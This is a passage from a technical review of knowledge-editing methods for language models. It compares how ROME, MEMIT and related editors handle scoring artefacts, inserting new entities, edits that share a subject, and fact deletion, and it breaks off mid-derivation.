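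In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested Llama2-7B before any edit, using KnowEdit's evaluation settings. The model scored 47.4% on the recent facts that KnowEdit uses for insertion and 37.5% on ZsRE, a question-answering set that it uses for modification. The model therefore appeared to know a larger share of the insertion facts than of the facts in ZsRE.

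The score does not establish that Llama 2 already knew half of the recent facts, because it may count answers as correct that the model could never produce by itself. Many editing papers use a shortcut called teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the experimenter feeds the model the question together with the correct answer, and collects its prediction for every token of the answer in a single pass. Each prediction can use the correct tokens before it, even if the model got those tokens wrong.

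Suppose the resident poet's name, Dana Whitlock, has four tokens: "Dana", "Wh", "it" and "lock". An unedited model won't predict "Dana", but it may well predict "lock" once the experimenter has supplied "Dana Whit". If it gets only that token right, it scores 25%, even though the poet doesn't appear in its training data.

It isn't entirely clear how KnowEdit's scores were affected. Zhang and colleagues write that their model generated its answers freely, but they take their accuracy measure from *Editing Large Language Models*. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes that measure as teacher-forced, with credit for each matching token. Huang and colleagues also found that Llama2-7B scored 61.4% on WikiBio before editing. Each correct answer there is a whole sentence from a biography, which a model would rarely write word for word, so the score must include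 a good deal of partial credit.

The score before editing can be far lower when the model generates answers freely. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, He, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-2-7B-Chat do this for ZsRE questions and used another model to judge whether each answer had the right meaning. Only 2.5% were correct before editing. The two studies may have used different versions of the questions, but most of the 37.5% on ZsRE was probably an artefact of scoring, and the same could be true of the 47.4% on recent facts.

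KnowEdit's near-identical scores for insertion and modification are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Most facts in its insertion set may be missing from the model, but the model would get almost half the credit without any edit, and few of the subjects are new. The result still counts against a strong form of the claim that insertion fails where modification succeeds, since ROME raised the score to about 97% on both kinds of fact.

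Huang and colleagues' own benchmark, HalluEditBench, avoids the high starting score. They turned Wikidata triples into questions, asked three models, and kept only the questions each model answered wrongly, so each model scores 0% before editing on its set of around 2,000 questions. In-context editing and the memory-based editor GRACE corrected these errors best. ROME generally scored below both but above MEMIT, which scored well below the 97% it had reached on the recent facts.

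This is a better test of correcting errors, but it mixes insertion with modification. A model that names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist has an outdated answer to replace, but one that names the wrong father for an obscure noble may just be guessing. The models also answered some reworded versions of the questions correctly before editing, so in some cases they must already have had the fact.

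### When the model writes its own answer

Yang and colleagues compared the usual scoring with conditions closer to ordinary use, in which they put a task instruction before the question, let the model write freely until it stopped, and had another model judge the answer. They used CounterFact and a new set, QAEdit, of 19,249 questions from three existing collections. From QAEdit, they used only questions that the model being edited had answered wrongly.

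The table shows edit success for single edits under the stricter conditions. Yang and colleagues used r-ROME, the corrected version of ROME. Fine-tuning here means training one MLP layer on the new answer.

| Model | Editor | CounterFact (%) | QAEdit (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | ROME | 83.6 | 58.5 | 25.1 |
| | MEMIT | 79.7 | 55.2 | 24.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 86.7 | 61.1 | 25.6 |
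| Mistral-7b | ROME | 86.6 | 55.5 | 31.1 |
| | MEMIT | 88.7 | 56.3 | 32.4 |
| | Fine-tuning | 73.3 | 56.2 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3-8b | ROME | 87.7 | 69.1 | 18.6 |
| | MEMIT | 88.2 | 64.9 | 23.3 |
| | Fine-tuning | 91.6 | 56.0 | 35.6 |

Under the usual scoring, ROME on Llama-2-7b-chat reached 99.6% on CounterFact and 95.5% on QAEdit. Under the stricter conditions, the gap grows from four points to 25. This could mean that insertion fails where modification succeeds, since QAEdit contains facts that the models seemed to lack.

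However, fine-tuning has a similar gap, which is larger than ROME's on Llama 3, smaller on Mistral and about the same on Llama 2. QAEdit therefore seems harder for reasons that don't depend on how ROME works. Its answers include full names such as Horacio Coppola, while many CounterFact answers are common words such as city names. QAEdit also mixes insertions with modifications, as HalluEditBench does.

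Much of the drop comes from what edited models generate after the answer, rather than from a failure to learn the fact. In a follow-up on 3,000 QAEdit questions, ROME's edit success on Llama 3 was 78.3% when Yang and colleagues cut each answer off at the length of the correct one, but 55.6% when generation ran until the model's own stopping point. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, then kept repeating the name. Other models added false or irrelevant details. Switching from teacher forcing to free generation mattered less, lowering ROME's score from 93.0% to 85.1% with other conditions held equal.

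Some newer work has adopted the stricter approach of testing edits with free generation. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats this as a core measure and warns that methods that score well with teacher forcing often do much worse without it, particularly after aggressive weight changes.

He and colleagues studied a harder kind of insertion, new events, using ELKEN, a dataset with several questions about each event. The models answered only 6–9% of these questions correctly before editing, so most of the answers were probably new to them. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ROME raised the score from 7.1% to 17.4% and AlphaEdit to 14.6%, while in-context editing reached 46.2%. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, ROME lowered the score from 5.9% to 2.4%, while in-context editing reached 38.4%.

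ROME was far behind in-context editing, but the comparison wasn't even. In-context editing received the original description of the event, while ROME had to add triples that GPT-4o had extracted from it, one after another. Single-layer fine-tuning also had to add the triples this way, and it scored 2.3% on Llama 2 and 4.8% on Llama 3.1, below the unedited model in both cases. So the problem affects more than locate-then-edit methods.

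He and colleagues also tested ordinary triples on one of the same models, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step. After single ROME edits, portability was 18.0% on ZsRE, 12.9% on events and 9.2% on false facts about popular subjects. But the starting scores differed, and ROME added 13.6 points on ZsRE, 5.4 on the false facts and only 3.9 on events. Events may pose some extra difficulty, but ROME was already poor at getting this model to reason from a changed fact.

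Results on the two modification sets can differ by more than any plausible effect of insertion. When He and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make all of a dataset's edits in sequence, Llama 3.1 gave the new answer in 69.5% of cases on ZsRE and only 30.5% on the false facts. A difference between an insertion set and a single modification set therefore needs careful interpretation.

### Recent, random and popular subjects

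RippleEdits has three subsets that allow a more detailed comparison. The "recent" subset consists of the 2,000 real facts from which KnowEdit took its insertion set. The other two each contain 1,000 edits that replace a true object with a false one of the same type. The subjects range from obscure to well known in the "random" subset and are all well known in the "popular" subset.

Cohen and colleagues scored the consequences of an edit only if the model gave the new object afterwards and had answered the relevant test questions correctly before the edit. Without the second condition, a failure might only mean that the model lacked some other fact it needed. The table shows how many edits passed these filters. The figures for the first four models are averages over whichever of the weight editors ROME, MEMIT and MEND they tested on each model.

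| Model | Recent, of 2,000 | Random, of 1,000 | Popular, of 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 XL | 853 (43%) | 689 (69%) | 722 (72%) |
| GPT-J | 801 (40%) | 717 (72%) | 760 (76%) |
| GPT-NeoX | 989 (49%) | 801 (80%) | 828 (83%) |
| LLaMA | 847 (42%) | 796 (80%) | 784 (78%) |
| GPT-3, in-context editing | 822 (41%) | 760 (76%) | 665 (67%) |

Far fewer of the recent edits passed, but the same gap appears for GPT-3, where the new fact was in the prompt and nobody changed any weights. An explanation that depends on ROME overwriting a stored fact can't account for the GPT-3 result. The gap could mean that insertions fail more often, which would be some of the best evidence for the claim, but the second filter may be responsible, because a model that knows little about a subject will have few test questions it can answer. Cohen and colleagues don't say how many edits each filter removed.

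After the edits that passed, models gave the new answer at least 86.8% of the time in every setting when a question used another name for the subject. They did much worse at drawing logical conclusions. For example, if an edit gives Prince a new sibling called Nicholas Carminowe, then Carminowe should also have Prince as a sibling. On this kind of question, GPT-J edited with ROME scored 53.8% in the random subset and 5.5% in the popular one.

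Both of these subsets consist of modifications, so the fall from 53.8% to 5.5% isn't a difference between modification and insertion. The subsets differ in how much there is to know about their subjects, with popular subjects having an average of 115 facts in Wikidata, almost nine times as many as random ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that changing a fact about a popular subject affects many related facts, which the edit fails to update. The subsets also contain different mixtures of relations, which may account for some of the fall.

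The popular subset, where models are most likely to hold the old fact, had by far the worst results on logical conclusions. It should have had the best if having a fact to overwrite made edits work better in general. However, when an edit added one object to a relation that can have several, models were better at keeping the objects they already knew if the subject was popular.

The failures also don't seem to come mainly from old facts surviving the edit. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failed test questions for each of three models after ROME edits. The models still gave the original answer in only 20.5–27% of them. More often, they declined to answer or produced something wrong or unrelated. In most of these failures, then, the edit had disrupted what the model knew without replacing it with anything coherent.

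### Does existing knowledge get in the way?

More recent work also finds that changing well-connected knowledge does more damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia, linking facts that share an entity. They replaced the objects of selected facts with plausible false ones in four models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, and counted how many other facts the models then got wrong.

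A fact counted as popular if many other facts in the network had the same object. Popular facts were more likely to go wrong after a neighbouring fact was changed, and changing a popular fact generally caused more errors elsewhere. The second effect was clear in one model and noisier in the other three. Errors reached facts up to five steps away from the changed fact. About 89% of the errors involved pairs of entities whose names weren't very similar, so similar names explained few of them.

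These experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, so they don't show how ROME would behave. But they suggest that the trouble with popular subjects in RippleEdits isn't limited to locate-then-edit methods.

A possible explanation is that a model arranges related entities in a regular pattern, which an edit can distort. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a small transformer trained from scratch. The training data described 2,048 entities arranged in three different circular orders, and each fact stated which entity was one to four steps away from another. After training, the model's internal vectors formed rings that matched these orders. The researchers then used ROME to change single facts.

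To measure the distortion, they took the distances between the vectors of every pair of entities before and after the edit. With D for the table of original distances and D′ for the new ones, the measure is

R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖

so R is 0 if every distance stays the same. When the false object was one step away from the true one, R was about 1.8, and accuracy on facts that the editor tried to preserve fell by 1.9 points. At two steps, R was over 20 and accuracy fell by 66.7 points. At four steps, R was about 28 and the fall was 75.4 points. Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. A true new answer is therefore no guarantee of a harmless edit.

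Nishi and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 3. They used MEMIT to make the model miscount the months of the year, with 36 edits in batches of four. The ring that the months form in the model's hidden states became more distorted as the false month got further from the correct one, and scores on a general reasoning benchmark gradually fell.

This suggests that the damage done by modifying a fact depends on how far apart the old and new objects are. An insertion has no old object, so it has no such distance. The experiment can't show whether adding a new entity would leave the existing pattern intact, because the model had seen all 2,048 entities in training. If a new name's key overlaps with those of familiar entities, inserting it could move those entities out of place.

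Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, come closest to asking whether the strength of the old answer matters. They measured how unlikely the model found the new object before and after each edit:

perplexingness = −log P_before(o* | s, r)

ineffectiveness = −log P_after(o* | s, r)

A new object's perplexingness is about 4.6 if its probability before the edit is 1%, and about 9.2 if it is 0.01%. If the two measures rise together, edits work less well when the new object is more surprising.

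The experiment tested 2,000 CounterFact edits on each of three models. For ROME, the correlation was 0.29 on GPT-2 Large, 0.26 on GPT-2 XL and only 0.06 on GPT-J. For MEMIT, it was 0.64, 0.49 and 0.08 on the same models. All six correlations are statistically significant, but they are close to zero on GPT-J, the largest model.

Ge and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the probability of the original object and how well the edit worked. Edits should have worked better on firmly held facts if these methods needed a fact to overwrite, and worse if old facts strongly resisted change. The paper doesn't give figures for this result, and ROME succeeds so often on CounterFact that there may have been little variation to explain, but it is still fairly direct evidence against both ideas.

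The likelihood of the new object may therefore be a better guide to difficulty than the presence of an old one. A model that has no information about the Harrow Spire would probably still assign some probability to "Seattle" as its city, since Seattle is a plausible place for a tower, but almost none to "Dana Whitlock" as the Space Needle's resident poet. Ge and colleagues' results on GPT-2 XL would predict that the Space Needle edit is harder than the Harrow Spire edit.

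## Can a new entity be built up from several edits?

Adding a new entity such as the Harrow Spire to a model means adding its city, height, architect and year of opening, each as a separate triple. But ROME and MEMIT take the key from the subject's name alone, so all four edits have the same key. A weight matrix returns only one output for each key, so it can't return the four different outputs that the edits specify.

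The same problem arises when someone changes several facts about a famous tower, so it doesn't depend on whether an old fact exists. It matters more for insertion because a new subject needs many facts, while an update to a known subject often changes only one.

Meng and colleagues define a MEMIT batch so that no two requests give the same subject and relation different objects. Two requests with the same subject and different relations are allowed, although they also conflict at the level of the key.

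### Two facts with one key

In ROME, the second edit replaces the first. Let k be the key for the Harrow Spire and write

u = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

so that uᵀk = 1. The first edit stores the city with the value v₁, and the new matrix is

W₁ = W₀ + (v₁ − W₀k)uᵀ

The second edit stores the architect with the value v₂:

W₂ = W₁ + (v₂ − W₁k)uᵀ

Because W₁k = v₁, everything that contains v₁ cancels, which leaves

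W₂ = W₀ + (v₂ − W₀k)uᵀ

ROME would have produced exactly this matrix by writing v₂ into the original model, so the model retains the city only if v₂ preserves it. It can, because the search for v₂ starts from the layer's current output, which is now v₁. But the loss covers only the architect and the prompt "Harrow Spire is a", so it doesn't penalize losing the city.

MEMIT can write both facts in one batch. Let r₁ and r₂ be the residuals, the gaps between the two target values and the layer's current output. The key matrix K₁ then has two identical columns, and MEMIT's general formula becomes

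Δ = (r₁ + r₂) kᵀ (C₀ + 2kkᵀ)⁻¹

The output for the Harrow Spire changes by Δk. To find it, let x = (C₀ + 2kkᵀ)⁻¹k, which means that

C₀x + 2k(kᵀx) = k

and therefore x = (1 − 2kᵀx) C₀⁻¹k. Multiplying by kᵀ and writing a for kᵀC₀⁻¹k gives kᵀx = (1 − 2kᵀx)a. Solving this for kᵀx gives a / (1 + 2a), so

Δk = (r₁ + r₂) · a / (1 + 2a)

Here a is the q from the earlier formula for a single edit, where the factor was a / (1 + a). If a is 10, MEMIT writes a single fact at 91% of its full strength, but two facts at only 48% each. For n facts the factor is a / (1 + na), which is just under 10% for ten facts and about 1% for a hundred.

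When a is large, the output for two facts is almost exactly halfway between v₁ and v₂, because the average of two targets minimizes the total squared error. Spreading the edit over several layers doesn't avoid this, because each layer still has one key and two targets.

AlphaEdit gives a similar result even when it makes the edits in sequence. After the first edit, it protects the output for key k, but the second edit has to change that same output. With b = kᵀPk, the second edit moves the output only b / (1 + 2b) of the way to v₂, or about half if b is large.

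### Why two facts may still coexist

Half of each residual may be enough, because a value vector has many components and the later layers may use different directions to answer questions about a city and about an architect.

As a made-up example with two components, suppose that r₁ = (6, 0) adds the city and r₂ = (0, 6) adds the architect. With a = 10, MEMIT adds about (2.9, 2.9). If the model needs at least 2 in a component to get the corresponding fact right, it gets both right. Suppose instead that the search for the architect had found (−4, 6). MEMIT would then add about (1.0, 2.9), and the first component would be too small for the model to get the city right.

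*Beyond the Covariance Trap* offers some evidence that real facts are closer to the first case. It compared the gradients (the directions in which the search would move the value) for different relations of the same subject. Their cosine similarity averaged only 0.04–0.08, so a small step towards one fact should do little to help or harm another.

The paper itself draws a more pessimistic conclusion from this. Its experiment searched for one value that satisfied several relations, then added random noise to measure how much the value tolerated before accuracy fell below 90%. The tolerated noise averaged 92.9 in length for a single fact, but only 23.3 for several. Rephrasing the original statement as a question or an instruction shifted the edited layer's output by 26.1 on average, which is more than 23.3. Two facts may therefore coexist on the prompts used for editing but disappear when a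 user phrases the question differently.

Edits are also less likely to coexist when the search takes the shortcut described earlier and finds a vector that produces "Seattle" for any question about the tower. Two such vectors would compete on every question. *Causal Path Alignment* (2025) attributes interference with a subject's other facts to this search and treats the weight update as a solved problem.

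### A hundred facts about John Smith

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, tested the effect of a shared subject directly. They took 100 facts about people from Wikidata, each with a different relation, and made two datasets, one in which every fact is about "John Smith" and one in which each fact is about a different person. The relations and objects are identical in both, so this isolates the effect of the subject much better than a comparison between unrelated datasets.

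MEMIT's edit success dropped sharply with just two John Smith facts in a batch and was below 50% with ten. The table shows edit success with all 100 facts in one batch.

| Model | MEMIT, different subjects (%) | MEMIT, one subject (%) | MEMIT-Merge, one subject (%) | Fine-tuning, different subjects (%) | Fine-tuning, one subject (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 30 | 55 | 23 | 26 |
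| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 31 | 67 | 23 | 28 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 | 47 | 52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 38 | 71 | 73 | 67 |

Fine-tuning one layer causes no comparable drop, which is evidence that the shared key is the cause. On the two Qwen models, fine-tuning scored only 23–28% and barely affected unrelated facts, so an unedited model may score about the same. If so, MEMIT added almost no knowledge of John Smith to the Qwen models, as expected if it wrote each fact at about 1% of its strength.

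MEMIT-Merge, the remedy that Dong and colleagues propose, searches for a single value for all of a subject's facts:

v = the vector that minimizes Σⱼ −log P_v[oⱼ | s, rⱼ]

The layer then has one target for the key instead of many. At batch sizes where MEMIT's edit success had fallen to about 50%, MEMIT-Merge stayed above 90%. One vector can evidently hold several facts if the search optimizes for them together, though with a hundred facts success was far from complete.

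Wording can also separate the keys, because the words before a name affect its key. One way is to put the relation first, as in "The name of the architect of the Harrow Spire is". On the smaller Qwen model, this pattern put the keys of John Smith's facts an average of 10.5 apart, compared with 0 for the usual pattern and about 26 for different people. Edits interfered less when the keys were further apart. But a question with the tower's name first would produce a different key, so it might not retrieve the fact.

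### The S²RKE benchmark

CounterFact could hardly have revealed this problem, since most of its subjects have only one edit (21,919 edits cover 20,391 subjects). *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark for it, S²RKE (Same-subject Related Knowledge Editing). The benchmark contains 22,064 edits for 4,503 subjects from YAGO, a public database of facts. Each subject has between three and thirteen edits, averaging 4.9. For example, the edits for the film *Double Xposure* change its location from China to a county in Poland, its year from 2012 to 1910, and its length from 6,300 to 7,200 seconds.

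All these edits replace true facts with false ones, so S²RKE tests several modifications of one existing subject rather than the construction of a new one. The edits share a key in both cases.

Duan and colleagues tested six editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2-7B. For each editor, they compared a series of edits to one subject with an equally long series to different subjects, and repeated every test 30 times. Their overall score, which combines edit success, generalization and specificity, was substantially lower for same-subject edits with ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a variant of MEMIT that also takes attention outputs into account.

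One study uses the term "related knowledge perturbation" for the damage that later edits do to earlier ones. After the last edit in a series, the first edit scored much lower if the two had the same subject. In two-edit tests with MEMIT on GPT-J, the two keys had a cosine similarity close to 1 if the subject was the same, and the first edit succeeded much less often. In a pilot test on CounterFact, adding more edits per subject lowered edit success and generalization but barely changed specificity or the model's ability to predict ordinary text, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the failures.

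Fine-tuning, MEND and an editor called KN were barely affected. KN also locates facts before editing them, but it changes individual neurons and does not write a new value for the subject's key. The effect therefore depends on how an editor stores the fact, not on whether it locates the fact first. But these three editors performed worse overall, so their performance also had less room to fall. The study didn't include memory-based or in-context editors.

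*Beyond the Covariance Trap* reports results for newer models on S²RKE, with 2,000 test questions phrased as instructions. Its proposed method, RoSE, also searches for one value per subject, but it averages over several phrasings of each fact and replaces C with the identity matrix.

| Editor | Qwen2.5-7B, edit success (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, generalization (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, edit success (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, generalization (%) |
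|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 26.0 | 38.7 | 22.4 | 41.2 |
| MEMIT | 50.5 | 44.7 | 35.9 | 44.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 44.1 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 52.8 | 75.1 | 58.5 |
| RoSE | 86.7 | 63.8 | 87.3 | 66.9 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit gained only 12–14 points over the unedited model on Llama, while a joint search gained more than 50. Specificity stayed within about one point of its starting level in every case.

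A second test in the paper is closer to building up a new entity, because it uses many facts about the same character from long conversations. Scores for word overlap with the right answer were poor even after editing, at 14–16% for MEMIT-Merge and 22–25% for RoSE, compared with 9–11% for the unedited models.

A joint search also needs all the facts at the start. If the Harrow Spire's height becomes public a month after its architect's name, the user has to repeat the search with both facts or risk losing one. This makes RoSE unsuitable for facts that arrive over time, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. In November 2026, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu et al.) still listed interference between edits to the same subject as an open problem.

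Shared parameters can cause edits to fail in other designs too. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes an editor that changes vectors linked to short sequences of tokens in the subject's name. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, fewer than 9% of the facts shared any updated vector with another fact, but these facts included 48 of the 49 failed edits.

### Writing a whole description

Another approach is to write a whole description of the entity into the model without first splitting it into triples. *Everything Is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced an editor for this called UnKE. ROME changes one MLP matrix and edits at the last token of the subject, whereas UnKE changes a whole layer, including attention, and edits at the last token of the question.

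For the question "What is the Harrow Spire?", UnKE first searches for a layer 7 output at the final token that makes the model generate the full description. It then trains layer 7 to produce this output. Two other loss terms keep the layer's output unchanged for ordinary text and for the question's earlier tokens.

At the last token, the model has already processed the relation, so questions about the tower's height and architect no longer share a key. But in a test with ordinary triples, simply moving the edit there reduced edit success from 77.9% to 44.1% for ROME and from 74.8% to 37.6% for MEMIT.

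Deng and colleagues tested UnKE on Llama-2-7B with UnKEBench, a set of 1,000 long answers. They measured ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words two texts share and is 100 for a perfect match. UnKE scored 98.7 on the original question and 77.7 on a reworded one, while ROME scored 45.1 and 39.1. But when they asked about separate facts from the text, UnKE's factual accuracy was 42.5%. The unedited model reached 94.6% with the text in the prompt.

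Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyEdit*, argue that a single hidden state has too little influence over a long text. They found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit became much worse once the target was longer than about 30 tokens. Their editor, AnyEdit, splits the text into chunks Y₁, Y₂, … and edits a separate hidden state for each. For chunk Yₖ, it gives the model the question and all the earlier chunks, then searches for a change δ to the hidden state at the chosen token that minimizes

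−log P_δ[Yₖ | X, Y₁, …, Yₖ₋₁]

where X is the question. A least-squares update like MEMIT's then writes these states into the weights. On UnKEBench with Llama-3-8B, AnyEdit's ROUGE-L was 93.0 and MEMIT's 30.5. On a different set of texts, AnyEdit scored 95.9 for the original question but only 46.5 for a reworded one. Tian, He and colleagues (2026), in *AnyEdit++*, refine the method by splitting the text where its meaning shifts instead of after a fixed number of tokens.

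A model that scores high for reproducing a text may still be unable to use the facts in it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, edited models with long texts and then asked only about particular facts. The table shows their ROUGE-L scores for Llama-3-8B. The first two columns use the same collection of texts, AKEW, with test items phrased as incomplete sentences or as questions.

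| Editor | AKEW, incomplete sentences | AKEW, questions | UnKEBench, questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 17.6 | 36.7 | 17.5 |
| AnyEdit | 19.7 | 35.3 | 13.6 |
| UnKE | 19.2 | 34.4 | 17.1 |
| AlphaEdit on separate triples | 34.7 | 40.1 | 31.6 |
| LoRA | 46.6 | 41.0 | 23.7 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 51.8 | 42.8 | 36.0 |
| COIN | 60.2 | 47.0 | 44.5 |

AnyEdit and UnKE score about the same as the unedited model, or worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these editors tie the text to the exact question used for the edit. UnKE seems to have replaced a key that covers every relation with one that covers too few questions.

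AlphaEdit with separate triples is the most direct test here of building knowledge from several edits. It does better than the two editors designed for long texts but worse than simple fine-tuning on AKEW and UnKEBench. Zhou and colleagues think the triples conflict because they come from the same text, and a shared key would be one obvious cause.

### Training on the text

In continued training, a model learns to predict each next token, as it did in its original training, but from text that contains the new facts. This doesn't require a key for the entity or a single vector that holds everything about it. But the facts can come to depend on the surrounding text.

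Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuned models recalled facts from later in a text much less reliably than facts at the start, with ROUGE scores up to 56% lower. The probability of the right answer almost recovered when they put the original preceding text, without the answer, before the question. They call this dependence on the preceding text "context reliance". For example, a model might learn the Harrow Spire's architect only as a continuation of the sentences about its location and height.

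They also prove a simplified version of the effect. In a small transformer where one relevant token and one incidental token receive nearly all the attention, a single training step teaches the model the right answer when both tokens are present, but the model returns to an older answer when the incidental token is removed. A real model takes many training steps and attends to many tokens, so the proof shows how the effect could arise but not how large it should be.

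Their remedy, COIN, adds two terms to the usual loss:

L = L_text + α · KL(P[· | all earlier tokens] ‖ P[· | last k tokens]) + β · ‖(W − W₀)K₀K₀ᵀ‖²

The first added term penalizes predictions that change when the model sees only the last k tokens. The second limits weight changes that would affect ordinary text, much as C does in ROME. COIN reduced the drop in ROUGE between early and late facts from 41.8% to 22.9%.

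In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, training on several rewordings of a text lowered accuracy for facts at every position. They suspect that the rewordings introduced errors, or still provided the same cues because their meaning was identical. If the rewordings also kept the facts in the same order, the architect would still always come after the location and height. Training on separate sentences slightly raised accuracy for later facts but lowered it for earlier ones, perhaps because words such as "it" no longer had anything to refer to. Rewordings that change the order and repeat the entity's name in every sentence would avoid both problems, so this experiment isn't strong evidence against continued training in general.

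*Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains context reliance as a kind of underfitting. Even before editing, Qwen2.5-7B had a lower loss on later sentences because the earlier ones made them more plausible. The pattern remained when the sentences were shuffled, so the later sentences weren't simply easier in themselves. Training therefore starts with a low loss on facts the model hasn't learned.

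FOVEATED makes the earlier text a less reliable cue. While the model trains on one sentence, the method randomly shifts the positions that attention assigns to the prompt and to each preceding sentence. It draws new shifts at every step and removes them after editing. Across five editors, two models and three benchmarks, ROUGE-L on questions about single facts rose in all 30 combinations, by an average of 4.4 points.

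The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave the complete key phrase when asked about a single fact, on one of these benchmarks.

| Editor | Without FOVEATED (%) | With FOVEATED (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| UnKE | 37.0 | 40.7 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 62.1 | 67.1 |
| LoRA | 71.2 | 77.2 |

All three editors reproduced the whole passage almost perfectly, with ROUGE-L scores of at least 94 before FOVEATED. The two that train directly on the text gave far more of its individual facts than the third. In Zhou and colleagues' setup, LoRA changes every MLP layer but did worse than fine-tuning one layer, so spreading the change more widely isn't reliably better.

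Training on text also helped models combine facts. On MQuAKE, a set of questions that require two to four reasoning steps, Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's score from 29.2% to 71.7%, compared with 42.0% for ROME and 40.2% for AlphaEdit. MQuAKE and the CounterFact-based texts mostly change facts about existing subjects, so these results can't establish that training would work equally well for the Harrow Spire. They do suggest that training on a good description of a new entity is a better starting point than converting the description into a series of ROME edits.

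## Can a locate-then-edit method delete a fact?

Deletion is more awkward than insertion for a locate-then-edit method. An insertion has no old object, which is fine because ROME never uses the old object. But ROME finds a value by searching for the vector that makes the new object likely, and a deletion has an old object but no new one.

The weight update also depends on a target value. ROME adds Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ to the matrix, where Λ is proportional to v* − Wk*, so it can't compute the update without some v*. A matrix also always returns some value for a key. The made-up layer from earlier returns 2 for the key (1, 1), and an edit could make it return 4, 0 or −3, but later layers would process any of these as information. Even zero would remove whatever else the layer contributes about the tower at the last token of "Space Needle", and other layers might still supply "Seattle".

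So anyone who wants to delete a fact this way has to choose a stand-in for the missing object. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, express this formally. They treat editing and unlearning, the usual name for removing information from a trained model, as a single problem, which is to find the weights θ′ that minimize

L_task + λ₁ · L_pres + λ₂ · R(θ′, θ)

The first term measures how far the model's predictions on the affected prompts are from a target distribution. The second penalizes changes on other prompts, and the third penalizes large changes to the weights. Editing and unlearning differ only in the target, which is the new fact for an edit and a "neutral" distribution for unlearning. The formula doesn't specify which distribution is neutral. Luo and colleagues avoid this choice in their unlearning experiments by teaching the models new facts in place of the old ones,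 which they consider closer to real use.

### Choosing a stand-in

A refusal such as "I don't know" is the most natural stand-in. ROME then searches for a vector at "Needle" that makes the model produce these words when asked for the city. The vector need not remove anything about Seattle. In Gemma 2, adding the direction that marks a name as unknown made the chat model refuse more often, and ROME's search might find a similar vector. If so, the model would treat the tower as unfamiliar, but the rest of its knowledge about the tower would still be in the weights.

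The refusal could also spread to other questions about the same subject. A model edited with ROME tends to give the new object even when a question is about a different relation, so a model edited to refuse to name the Space Needle's city might also refuse to give its height. That would be a fault in an edit about the Space Needle, but it may be acceptable to someone who wants to remove a private person's address from the model.

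Another option is to replace the fact with a meaningless answer. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) used the word "dummy", which worked better in its tests than "I don't know". *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that uses the end-of-text token, so that the model stops where the answer should be. Technically, both are ordinary edits, in which the model learns, for example, that the Space Needle is in the city of "dummy".

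A false answer such as "Portland" would hide the true one but mislead the user. Patil and colleagues included this option only for comparison, because wrong answers to sensitive questions are undesirable.

The remaining option is to lower the probability of the old answer, which Hase and colleagues call fact erasure. It's the only one that uses the old object and needs no new one. Patil and colleagues score it as

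1 − P′(o) / P(o)

where P(o) is the old object's probability before the edit and P′(o) its probability afterwards. If "Seattle" falls from 30% to 0.3%, the score is 0.99. The lost probability has to go somewhere, though, and the loss doesn't determine where. It could go to "Tacoma" or to a word like "the". The search still ends with a particular vector, and ROME writes this vector into the weights as it would any other value. In this case the stand-in is simply whatever the search happens to find.

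### Striking a pair from the memory

Wang and colleagues tried to remove facts more directly. ROME and MEMIT treat a layer's matrix as the best fit to a list of key-value pairs, so deleting a fact should mean removing its pair from the list and refitting the matrix. Wang and colleagues consider this impractical because nobody knows which values the model stored during training.

A short calculation shows a further difficulty. Let W be the best fit to all the pairs, with C = KKᵀ, and remove one pair (k, v). The new best fit W′ satisfies

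W′(C − kkᵀ) = WC − vkᵀ

Multiplying both sides by C⁻¹k and writing a for kᵀC⁻¹k gives

W′k = (Wk − a·v) / (1 − a)

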